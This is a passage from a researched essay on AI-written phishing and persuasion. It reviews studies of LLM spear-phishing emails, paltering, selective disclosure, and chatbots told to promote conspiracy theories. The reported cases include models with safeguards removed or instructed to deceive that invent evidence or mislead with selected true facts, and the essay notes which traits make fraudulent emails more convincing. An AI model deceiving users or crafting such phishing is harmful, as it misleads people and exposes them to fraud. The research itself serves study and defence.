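After rating the emails, participants explained what was and wasn't convincing about their highest- and lowest-rated ones. Of the 329 comments about personal details, 220 said the details helped and 109 said they hurt. One participant was convinced by an email about "something I would be doing often in my job". Others caught errors, such as an email that told someone who doesn't do lesson plans to bring theirs, and one that mentioned an events coordination team that didn't exist. Some details were too vague to help, such as a reference to an unspecified conference.

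The participants had supplied the facts, so most of the errors must have come from what the model added. A fraudulent request can't consist only of true statements about the recipient, because the attacker has to give a reason for writing, and the real reason is theft. In the email to Dana, the attacker knew that Priya was away and that the survey was due on Friday, and so had little to invent. An attacker who knew only Dana's job title would have to guess what Dana was working on. The argument that true statements hold up when checked therefore applies to the facts an attacker has found, but not to the guesses used to turn those facts into a pretext.

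An email with fewer personal details can be more believable. The paper describes one participant who gave 100 out of 100 to a notice about an employee benefits portal whose only personal detail was the employer. The same participant gave 70 to an email that named a coworker and their joint project, and would not have opened its link. Notices to all staff are normally impersonal, so nothing seemed to be missing from the benefits notice.

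### Objections to the request and the channel

Many of the other comments concerned things that accurate facts can't fix.

| Subject of the comment | Made the email more convincing | Made it less convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details | 220 | 109 |
| Style of writing | 152 | 174 |
| Benefit, favour or reward | 72 | 23 |
| Sender | 61 | 84 |
| Urgency | 43 | 39 |
| Requested action | 38 | 123 |
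| Channel | 4 | 58 |

Style attracted the most complaints, but almost as many comments praised it. Comments were much more one-sided about the email's request, where 76% were negative, and the channel, where 94% were. One participant wrote that "any message to verify credentials is probably" an attack. Another would look for a shared document in Microsoft Teams before opening an emailed link to it, and a third would have expected a telephone call.

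These numbers count what people mentioned, which may differ from what swayed them. The survey also asked everyone for a weakness in even their favourite email, so some complaints may not have occurred to participants unprompted. The channel figures are the least reliable. Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 103 responses to check whether they agreed, and neither used the channel category, although its rate in the full set suggests about nine cases. One researcher then coded the remaining responses alone, so it is unknown whether a second person would have counted the same 58 complaints.

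Studies of real inboxes also suggest that the requested action affects whether people believe an email. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had caught. The experts first tried to make sense of the message and noticed small things that seemed off. Usually, a link meant to get them to do something then made them think of phishing. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021), in *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, surveyed 297 people without technical training about a suspicious email they remembered. These people often had information that filters and IT departments could not have, such as whether they had been expecting the email and what requests such emails usually contain. Both studies covered emails that someone had come to suspect, so they can't show how often a well-chosen request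 raises no suspicion.

The complaints about style weaken the argument's claim that a text generator removes the faults that make readers suspicious. GPT-4o doesn't misspell company names, but participants objected to its flattery and stock phrases, and one took "I hope this finds you well" as a sign of a scam. Others found the tone wrong for their workplace, and one called it far too white-collar for the people they dealt with. A newer model could probably avoid most of these problems, especially if it had a few real emails from the office to imitate.

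The request is harder to disguise, because an attacker has to ask for something. Even when an email is accurate, readers can therefore doubt what it asks for and how it arrived. But in 38 comments, participants said the request made the email more convincing, and an attacker who knows an office well can ask for something its staff do every day. Participants objected most readily to requests for passwords and sensitive documents, but a first email does not have to ask for either.

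### What "fooled" meant in an earlier comparison

In September 2026, the Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reported that AI-generated messages fooled people 28% of the time in a Brigham Young study, compared with 21% for human-written ones. KSL gave the same figures, which come from a 25-person pilot study of text messages. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) compared messages from GPT-4 with messages from students. A journal published the study in August 2026.

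Each participant received 12 printed messages based on their own job, hobbies and social media posts. GPT-4 had written six and students the other six. Participants ranked the messages from most to least likely to get a click, then marked the point above which they would click. Press reports counted the messages above that mark as having "fooled" participants. These included 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages and 32 of the students' 150. Nobody actually clicked on anything, although participants did not yet know that the messages were simulated phishing.

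With so few people, the true difference could be anything from 3 percentage points in the students' favour to 16 in GPT-4's. The paper concludes that the study does not establish that GPT-4 was better or that the two were equal. KSL also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases. The nearest figure in the paper is 72%, which counts the 12 of 25 participants with whom GPT-4 did better and the six with whom it tied with the students. By the same method, the students matched or outperformed GPT-4 with 13 of the 25, or 52%.

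The comparison also favoured GPT-4 in ways that had little to do with persuasion. The students had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages, and most of them typed a placeholder where the link should go. The researchers replaced the placeholders with shortened links, which ten of the 25 participants said they distrusted. Only one of GPT-4's messages needed a replacement link. GPT-4's messages were also about 40% longer, and longer messages did better whoever wrote them. When the researchers adjusted for length and topic, the gap between GPT-4 and the students shrank further.

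The topic of the message made a clearer difference than its author. Participants would have clicked on 38% of messages about their job, 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those based on a social media post.

Near the end of the interview, the researchers told participants that AI had written at least one of the messages and asked which. Participants were right 156 times out of 300, or 52%, which is no better than guessing. They were judging who wrote a message, not whether it was honest, so the result is limited evidence of how well people detect fraud. The students' messages were as fraudulent as GPT-4's, and many people now use AI to write genuine messages.

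Participants gave much more definite reasons for distrusting particular messages. One said, "There's no Mike at work." Another was asked about a payment but had nothing to do with payments. A third noticed that a message supposedly from their boss began with the boss introducing himself. Accurate information could also make a message suspicious when the sender had no good way of knowing it. One participant rejected a message about their studio equipment because they had never put that information online.

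## Misleading people with true statements alone

Unlike the email to Dana, which misrepresents its sender, the bus lane email misleads without any false statements. Psychologists were studying how well this kind of deception works before language models could write usable emails.

### Paltering in a property sale

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three ways to mislead. Suppose a car has twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. A seller who says no is lying. A seller who replies that it started without trouble in freezing weather last week is paltering. If the buyer instead remarks that the car seems to work perfectly, a seller who doesn't correct this is lying by omission.

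In their main test of paltering's effects, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and bargained face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial development, and students earned more if they sold at a higher price. They knew the buyer ran a residential development firm, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether the buyer planned to develop the land commercially.

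The buyers planned to build something other than housing. Some admitted it, and others lied that they would build housing. The rest paltered, meaning they misled with true statements, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept | Trust in the buyer, before the truth came out (1–7) | Buyer's honesty, after the truth came out (1–7) |
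|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.67 | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.05 | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.82 | 2.32 |

The palter lowered the sellers' price by about $7 million and the lie by about $8 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the prediction that true statements leave people with false beliefs nearly as often as lies do. Asking a direct question did not protect the sellers, because most of them did not realise that the buyer had avoided answering it. They trusted the palterers about as much as they trusted the honest buyers.

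However, the sellers already had reason to expect housing, since they knew what the firm usually built. No group of sellers bargained with a buyer who kept quiet about the plan, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the palter from what the sellers would have assumed anyway. It may be harder to mislead someone who starts out expecting the opposite.

### What paltering gained and cost

The buyers in that experiment always offered $60 million on paper, which made a deal almost certain. In a later experiment, ordinary participants played both sides and bargained by online chat. Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to avoid the question about their plans while saying only true things, and told the others to answer it directly and honestly. Among sellers whose buyers were told to avoid the question, 83% wrongly believed that the buyer planned housing, compared with 38% of the other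 sellers.

Among buyers who reached a deal, those told to palter (mislead with true statements) made 16% more profit than those told to be honest. But seven of the palter group's 47 negotiations ended without a deal, compared with one of 51 in the honest group. With these failures included, the two groups' average profits were nearly equal, at $10.6 million for the palter group and $10.5 million for the honest group. The difference in failure rates is based on only eight failed negotiations. The trial may also understate both the benefits and the harms of paltering, because only about half of the buyers told to be honest answered honestly, and a fifth of those told to be honest paltered.

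Buyers who had been told to palter, or mislead with true statements, rated their own honesty at an average of 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they learned the truth. In another experiment, 155 people imagined a similar sale and judged paltering about as unethical as lying.

Many people who would hesitate to lie seem willing to palter, or mislead with true statements. Rogers and colleagues offered 550 people online a bonus for selling an imaginary car. Some could either tell the truth or lie, and others could either tell the truth or palter. Lying had an 80% chance of earning the bonus and paltering only 60%, yet 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

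The paper also includes a survey of 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they told outright lies. The survey results warrant more caution than the experiments. Harvard concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. On the paper's Many Co-Authors web page, *Living #49*, three of Gino's four co-authors report that she was involved in collecting data for the survey but not for any of the experiments. The fourth does not know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

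The damage to a palterer's reputation depends on whether the target finds out and whether the two deal with each other again. In the experiments, the researchers always revealed the truth, but Rogers and colleagues note that nobody knows how often people discover palters in ordinary life. The bus lane campaigner lives among the people who received the email and could lose their trust, while a sender who can write under a new name every week risks much less.

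### Four ways to manipulate information

In 1992, the communication researcher Steven McCornack published information manipulation theory, which describes a wider range of misleading messages. As a doctoral student, he had asked students what they would say in situations that tempt people to lie. He expected to sort their answers into truths and lies, but the typical answer mixed the two.

To explain such answers, McCornack drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who had argued that conversation works because people expect one another to give enough information and to be truthful, relevant and clear. According to McCornack, deceivers secretly violate one or more of these expectations while the listener assumes they are meeting them.

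| What the listener expects | How a deceiver breaks the expectation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information | Leaves out something that matters | The bus lane email omits the six new shops |
| Truth | States a falsehood | "This car has never had problems" |
| Relevance | Answers a different question | "We have only ever developed residential property before" |
| Clarity | Is vague or ambiguous | "Residents have complained about the lane", when two have |

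Only one of the four methods requires a false statement. Attentive readers can notice vagueness, or an answer that doesn't fit the question, from the words alone. But they can't notice an omission unless they already know the missing fact, which makes omission especially useful to the writer of a one-sided email.

McCornack tested the theory with Timothy Levine, who later developed truth-default theory. People judged messages that broke any of the four expectations to be more deceptive than straightforward ones, and falsehoods to be the most deceptive. In a later study in Hong Kong, participants considered falsehoods and irrelevant answers deceptive, but not omissions or vagueness. Whether readers consider the bus lane email deceptive may therefore depend partly on where they live.

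In 1996, critics led by the communication scholar Scott Jacobs objected that the theory did not explain how a misleading message creates a false implication. McCornack disputed this but came to regard the original version as a useful description of deception rather than a real theory, and he published a fuller one with colleagues in 2014. The four categories describe ways to deceive but don't predict which will work best.

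### News articles made of selected facts

In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) tested whether selected facts can change opinions about the news. They used language models to write articles that were positive or negative about their subject. Some articles used only facts selected from mainstream news reports, some exaggerated, and some included fabrications. In a randomised experiment, lying strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than selected facts did.

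If this result holds generally, propagandists can stick to the truth, lose little persuasiveness, and avoid being caught out by fact-checkers. This applies most clearly where the press has already reported facts that favour each side. A propagandist would still have to lie to convince residents that the bus lane has doubled road deaths when nobody has died.

An earlier experiment by two members of the team shows that this kind of article needs little original research. In *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers* (2024), Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider used press coverage of a rise in American interest rates in March 2023. GPT-4 labelled every sentence as a fact, an opinion or a quotation, and as positive, negative or neutral. After removing duplicates, the researchers had a GPT model write articles from 16 positive facts or 16 negative ones. In some versions they also slanted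 the tone and added opinions and quotations. Reading a single slightly slanted article changed how people saw the rate rise, and negative articles had more effect than positive ones.

People were misleading one another with true news stories long before they could use language models to do it. The University of Pennsylvania's engineering school gives the example of the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 American election. It reported that military ballots, most of them votes for Donald Trump, had been found in the trash. The story was true, but its headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

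The school's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes a related 2024 study by Allen and two colleagues. They estimated that unflagged Facebook posts that discouraged vaccination had 46 times the impact of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. The unflagged posts included an accurate report of a healthy person who died after a vaccination. The estimate is of total impact, which depends on how many people saw the posts as well as how persuasive they were, so it doesn't show that a true story is 46 times as persuasive as a false one. Some of the unflagged posts may also have been inaccurate.

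Unlike an article, a chatbot can adapt to a reader's objections. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to keep to accurate information. *JANUS* (2026), a standard test for language models, measures how far they use true facts to give a distorted picture when they have a goal to pursue.

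### Does the truth have an advantage?

Allen's finding may seem to conflict with *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025), which found that messages their writers intended to be true were more persuasive than those intended to be false. People were also more willing to share them. The four experiments had 4,607 participants and used messages written by people and by language models. Two tested messages meant to persuade, and two tested messages meant to attract attention. Messages persuaded mainly because they seemed true, whereas positive emotion and social engagement did more to explain sharing.

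Fay and colleagues compared messages intended to be true with messages intended to be false, while Allen and colleagues compared two ways of slanting a story, one of which used only facts. A message in Fay's experiment could be true, persuasive and badly one-sided, and it would still count in favour of true messages.

Together, the studies strengthen the argument about accurate emails, because if people are persuaded mainly by what seems true, a writer who wants to mislead them has a good reason to use real facts. Fay and colleagues conclude that truth has a competitive edge in the marketplace of ideas, but this edge would help readers reach true conclusions only if the true statements they saw were reasonably representative of the facts.

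The advantage probably comes from what a writer can say when telling the truth, since readers often can't tell whether a particular sentence is true. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) conclude in *Why Don't People Lie More?* that people wrongly believe the truth is more persuasive. That could still be compatible with Fay's result if the advantage comes from people writing different messages when they try to be truthful.

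### Working out what an email leaves out

Readers can sometimes correct for missing facts without knowing what those facts are. Suppose ten pieces of evidence bear on the claim that the bus lane has harmed trade on Mill Road, with four supporting it and six counting against it. Each supporting piece doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each opposing piece halves them.

A resident with no opinion starts at odds of 1 to 1. The four favourable pieces raise the odds to 16 to 1, and the six unfavourable ones halve them six times, to 1 to 4. Someone who has seen all the evidence should therefore give the claim a 20% chance of being true. But the campaigner's email includes only the four favourable pieces, so a resident who takes them at face value stops at 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

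Now suppose the resident knows that ten pieces exist and that the campaigner would have included every favourable one. The other six must be unfavourable, so the resident can halve the odds six times and get 20%, the same result as if the email had included all ten pieces. This estimate depends heavily on how many pieces the resident thinks there are.

| Pieces of evidence the resident thinks exist | Missing pieces, assumed unfavourable | Probability that the lane harmed trade |
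|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 94% |
| 6 | 2 | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 20% |
| 12 | 8 | 6% |

The resident also has to be right that the campaigner included everything favourable. If six of the ten pieces supported the claim but the email had room for only four, the full evidence would put the probability at 80%. A resident who assumed that all the missing pieces were unfavourable would be too suspicious and still arrive at 20%.

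### When silence gives the sender away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a sender might reveal all the favourable information and even most of the unfavourable. Their models assume that the sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the other side can check whatever the sender reveals.

Suppose five used cars look identical but are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000. Each owner has an inspection report that proves the car's value and can choose whether to show it. If nobody shows a report, buyers will pay the average, $3,000, so the owner of the $5,000 car gains by showing one. The remaining four cars are worth $2,500 on average, so the owner of the $4,000 car now gains by showing a report too. The average of the rest then falls to $2,000, so the owner of the $3,000 car shows a report, and then to $1,500, so the owner of the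 $2,000 car does the same. Only the owner of the $1,000 car is left with no reason to show a report, and buyers can infer that car's value from the owner's silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom applied the same reasoning to a salesperson who has several pieces of information about a product and chooses which to reveal. If the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, the salesperson gains nothing by hiding it. The resident in the bus lane example who counts six missing pieces of information as unfavourable is using this strategy.

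Unravelling depends on buyers knowing that every owner has a report. Suppose instead that half the owners of each kind of car never had an inspection. Buyers then couldn't tell whether an owner who showed no report was hiding a bad one or didn't have one. They would pay about $2,570 for a car without a report, so anyone whose report showed a value of $1,000 or $2,000 would do better to hide it. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, using the example of company managers whose investors don't know whether the managers have any news to disclose.

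A resident who doesn't know how much evidence exists about the bus lane is in a similar position to these buyers. Suppose the resident starts out 50% confident in the claim and thinks it equally likely that there are four pieces of evidence or ten. Suppose also that each piece has a two in three chance of favouring the claim if it is true and a one in three chance if it is false. Four favourable pieces out of four would raise the resident's confidence to 94%, while four out of ten would lower it to 20%. Weighing both possibilities, the resident ends up at about 51%, which is much better than 94% but still far from the 20% that the full evidence supports.

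*Selected Facts*, a later economics paper, models politicians, managers and expert witnesses who choose which facts to present. In the model, they have to choose facts so that different situations look the same to the audience.

Language models could make it harder for readers to guess how much evidence a writer has searched through. If each piece of evidence has a one in three chance of favouring a false claim, a campaigner who finds 12 pieces can expect about four that support it. A model that finds 60 can expect about 20. Taken at face value, those 20 facts would multiply the odds in favour of the false claim by about a million. Readers used to campaigners who have only a handful of facts would not allow for the 40 that the model left out. Real facts often overlap and rarely carry equal weight, so the numbers would be less extreme in practice, but a larger search would still produce more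 support for false claims.

Readers also need to know what the sender wants. The bus lane email openly asks for a vote, but a news article may not make its aim clear. Senders also don't always hide inconvenient facts. Ndiaye (2026) asked 1,200 American adults whether to share verified immigration statistics with people who held mistaken beliefs. Participants chose to share them more than 80% of the time, but were about eight percentage points more likely to share statistics that suited their politics. A reader who assumed that these senders had left out every unfavourable fact would usually be wrong.

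Readers may not make the inference even when they have the information they need. The sellers in Rogers's face-to-face experiment knew that the buyer wanted a low price, and they had just asked a question that the buyer could easily have answered. A buyer who intended to build housing would have had good reason to say so. By Milgrom's reasoning, the sellers should therefore have concluded from the evasive reply that the plan was commercial, but only 8% did.

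## Chatbots told to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims

A chatbot can find out what a reader doubts and look for a fact that addresses that doubt. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested how well this works in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, released in January 2026. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,724 Americans. In the third, they told a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims.

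### How the experiments worked

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, sending up to ten messages, and rated their belief again. The chatbot argued for the theory with some participants, chosen at random, and against it with the rest. Starting with unsure participants left room for their ratings to rise or fall.

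The experiments differed mainly in the chatbot. The first used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had retrained to refuse almost nothing. The second used the standard model. In both, the researchers allowed the chatbot to lie and invent evidence. The third also used the standard model, but the researchers told it to make only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on.

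The team automated the fact-checking. One language model split the chatbot's replies into separate factual claims. Another, connected to a search engine, looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). This method can catch an invented document or a wrong date, but not an omission, because it scores each claim separately. It would give every factual sentence in the bus lane email a score of 100.

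| Chatbot | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

When the chatbot was free to lie, it raised belief in the theories by arguing for them about as much as it lowered belief by debunking them. The instruction to be accurate cut the rise to about two-fifths of the standard model's and made little difference to the debunking. A July 2026 revision of the paper puts the remaining rise at 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6), a small effect that chance can't plausibly explain.

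Very large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against their theory than among those who heard the case for it, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show.

Truth might have had a bigger advantage among people with firmer opinions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability. The participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 in most conversations. The adviser argued for a right or wrong answer that the researchers had chosen. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the models were only about one percentage point more likely to succeed when arguing for the truth. Among people who were 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points, mostly because those who were confident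 and right were hard to talk out of their answers.

Costello's participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and the truth of a conclusion seems to matter least for people who are unsure. The same applies to a resident who has never thought about the Mill Road bus lane.

### Why the accuracy instruction weakened the misleading side

One reason is that GPT-4o did not always follow its instructions. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory using accurate claims, it argued for the theory in only about 85% of conversations. When they told it to argue against one, it did so in 99.5%. The researchers read 60 of the conversations in which the model had not argued for the theory as instructed. Often it had started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, slightly more than when the model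 was told to debunk the theory.

The model was also less persuasive when it did comply. In those conversations, its effect was about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's.

The effects of weaker persuasion and non-compliance can be roughly separated. If 85% of conversations raise belief by 7.6 points and 15% lower it by 14.4, the average rise is about 4.3 points, close to what the researchers observed. If the model had always complied, the average would have been 7.6. Weaker persuasion therefore accounts for a little over four points of the fall from 11.9, and non-compliance for about three. On these figures, non-compliance was the smaller cause, although Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the fall largely to it.

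Nobody could step in when the chatbot changed sides during a live conversation, but someone preparing an email can read the draft, see that it argues for the wrong side and ask for another. So 7.6 points is a better guide than 4.8 to what accurate claims can achieve by email. The 7.6 points are about three-fifths of what the standard model achieved when it was free to lie.

Even that figure may be somewhat high for conspiracy theories in general, because GPT-4o probably gave up most often on the theories with the least true material behind them. The researchers accounted for this by looking only at theories the model would argue both for and against. Arguing for these theories still had about three points less effect than arguing against them, though the confidence interval barely excludes zero.

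The most likely reason accurate arguments persuade less is that the chatbot had fewer facts to use. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed features from a debunking chatbot one at a time to see which it needed. With all its features, the chatbot lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points. When told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and belief dropped by only 3.8 points. If chatbots persuade mainly through facts, one that can't invent them will have too few when most of the evidence is against its position.

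The wording of the accuracy instruction may also have contributed. It required logical as well as factual accuracy, and a misleading argument made of true statements usually depends on a bad inference. A model told only to avoid false statements would have had more freedom to make such arguments. The third experiment is therefore a stricter test than the argument about accurate emails requires, and it may understate how persuasive a writer could be with selected facts.

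### How accurate claims still raised belief

When the chatbot was told to use only accurate claims, its claims averaged about 90 out of 100 for accuracy, but people still believed the conspiracy theories more after talking to it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues interpret this as paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. They think the model stressed suggestive facts, left out context and put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. They argue that the truth of each claim may be only weakly related to the truth of the conclusion it supports.

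An average score of 90 can include a false claim. If nine claims score 100 and an invented tenth scores 0, the average is 90, and the invented claim could be the one that changed the reader's mind. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which they had told the model to promote a theory.

| Chatbot | Average rise in belief | Rise in the most accurate quarter of conversations |
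|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.7 | 10.7 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.8 | 5.1 |

This comparison rules out the idea that the chatbots succeeded only in conversations full of falsehoods, but it can't show that the falsehoods added nothing. The researchers chose this analysis after the experiments and had not randomly assigned conversations to be more or less accurate. Accuracy varied with the theory under discussion, so the most accurate quarter probably includes more theories with plenty of true material to draw on. That material may also make those theories easier to promote.

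The table also shows that the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, more than twice the rise under the accuracy instruction. If the only difference were that true claims are weaker than false ones, these two figures should have been closer. Part of the gap must come from the conversations in which the instructed model argued against the conspiracy theory. The rest suggests that the instruction changed how the model argued as well as which facts it used, perhaps by making it add context that someone using true claims to mislead would leave out. The study did not test that explanation directly.

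Even the chatbots that were allowed to lie used mostly accurate information. With the safeguards removed, about 27% of the claims supporting a theory scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with 12% of those opposing one.

A rise in belief is an error only if the theory is false or the belief ends up stronger than the full evidence would justify. Participants chose their own theories, and some concerned the origin of COVID-19, parts of which are still in dispute. The experiments measured the rise but did not determine, for each theory, how strongly a well-informed person would believe it.

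Participants showed little sign of noticing that they were hearing only selected facts. In the third experiment, they rated the chatbot arguing for the theory as slightly more informative and collaborative than the one arguing against it. This result is uncertain, because the July revision's pooled analysis of all its experiments favours the debunking chatbot.

Models rarely mislead with true statements alone unless someone asks them to. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations, some of them with human advisers. Models arguing for a wrong answer made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. Only 1.4% of all the conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. The questions gave little opportunity to mislead with only true statements. One asked people whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the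 same size would have the smoother surface, and few facts point to the wrong answer.

After adjusting for other tactics, Jones's team found that misleading statements were associated with greater persuasion. However, the coders agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other label, so the estimate is rough. Their disagreement is also some evidence that this kind of deception is hard to identify, even for people who are looking for it and have the right answer in front of them.

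### A second conversation reversed the effect

After hearing the case for a theory, each participant talked to a second chatbot that was told to correct the first. It had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and the first chatbot's instructions, and it rebutted the errors in detail. Participants then rated their belief a third time, and they typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. Belief also fell considerably in the experiment where the first chatbot had been told to be accurate and had said little that was false.

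This is encouraging for anyone answering a one-sided argument, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because the correcting chatbot knew exactly what each person had read and replied within minutes. A council may not know what any of the emails said if a model writes a different one to every household. It could more easily answer a campaigner who wrote to the whole residents' list, by replying to the same list and mentioning the six new shops.

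It also isn't clear how much of the reversal happened because the correction was accurate and how much because it came last. A chatbot arguing against a theory lowered belief by 11 to 13 points without any misleading conversation beforehand, so it isn't surprising that one could undo a rise of similar size. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to give some people the accurate case first and the misleading one last. That would have been hard to justify, since those people would have left the study misinformed.

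For the same reason, nobody knows how long the misleading effect would have lasted. In earlier experiments of this kind, debunking by a chatbot still had its effect two months later. Other corrections have a mixed record. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research in which fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain still improved accuracy after two weeks, but fact-checks on COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks. A belief based on selected facts might also fade, or it might last until the person came across the missing facts.

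Correcting one claim doesn't prepare people to judge the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people judged news items about 21 percentage points more accurately with a chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, they had become about 15 points less accurate at judging new items on their own just after a session, mainly because they missed more of the fake ones.

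### Newer models

For the July revision, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues added a fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants and four models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. They told each model to argue for or against the participant's theory and allowed it to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Claims that were false | Change in belief |
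|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Three of the models raised belief by more than GPT-4o had, though with different participants. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok or Gemini, though its share of false claims was about half of theirs. This fits the view that a persuasive case doesn't need many false claims, but the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

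The fourth experiment did not repeat the accuracy instruction, so the figure of 4.8 points comes from GPT-4o alone. A newer model might do better because it can find more facts that support its argument. It might also refuse more often, as GPT-5.2 did without any instruction to be accurate.

Refusals seem to depend heavily on the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Yet Claude promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations. GPT-5, which is closely related to the model that refused to promote them, never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations with Jones's participants. Few developers would want a model to refuse to write against a bus lane, so such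 safeguards are unlikely to stop the email to the residents.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually posted anything. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot had argued for the theory, the proportion rose by about nine points with Claude or Grok and four with Gemini, but any of these increases could be due to chance. People seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they come to believe. A campaigner who wants residents to write to a councillor may therefore find that an email changes opinions without producing many letters.

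### How much carries over to email

GPT-4o was substantially less persuasive when limited to accurate claims than when it could lie. If accurate emails were as hard to resist as has been argued, the difference should have been small. Allen's team, however, found that news articles made of selected facts were as persuasive as articles containing fabrications.

The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. The press had already reported both favourable and unfavourable facts about the events in Allen's articles. Most conspiracy theories have much less true evidence for them, and a great deal against them. This makes it hard to mislead people about them without lying, but the chatbot still had some success. Mill Road is more like Allen's articles, because it is true that four shops closed and an ambulance sat in traffic.

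The experiments used conversations, whereas an email is a single message. This seems to matter less than one might expect, at least in debunking, since a single tailored message in *Just the Facts* kept about 79% of the full conversation's effect. Halving the length of the chatbot's replies made no detectable difference. Telling participants beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference either, but that comparison could easily have missed a loss of a third or more of the effect. The disclosure result is still relevant to the bus lane example, because the residents can see which side the campaigner is on. If it also holds for misleading arguments, knowing the sender's purpose would not protect them much.

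In Costello and Pelrine's experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory. An AI-written email signed by a neighbour would not benefit from that trust. That may not matter, since another study found that chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

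The larger difference is how much attention people pay. Costello and Pelrine's participants had signed up for a study, picked a topic that interested them and told the chatbot what they thought about it, so the chatbot could answer the doubts they raised. A campaigner rarely knows what a particular resident doubts, and the resident has no reason to read to the end. We can also learn very little about the email to Dana from the experiments, because the chatbots did not pose as anyone's colleague or ask participants to sign in anywhere.

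## Political persuasion by number of factual claims

When Costello and Pelrine's team told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, it probably ran short of facts. On most political questions, each side has more facts to draw on. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political positions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), and concluded that the models persuaded people largely through the number of factual claims they made.

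### Eight ways to argue

British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments involved 42,357 people, but the researchers report 76,977 participants because many people took part more than once.

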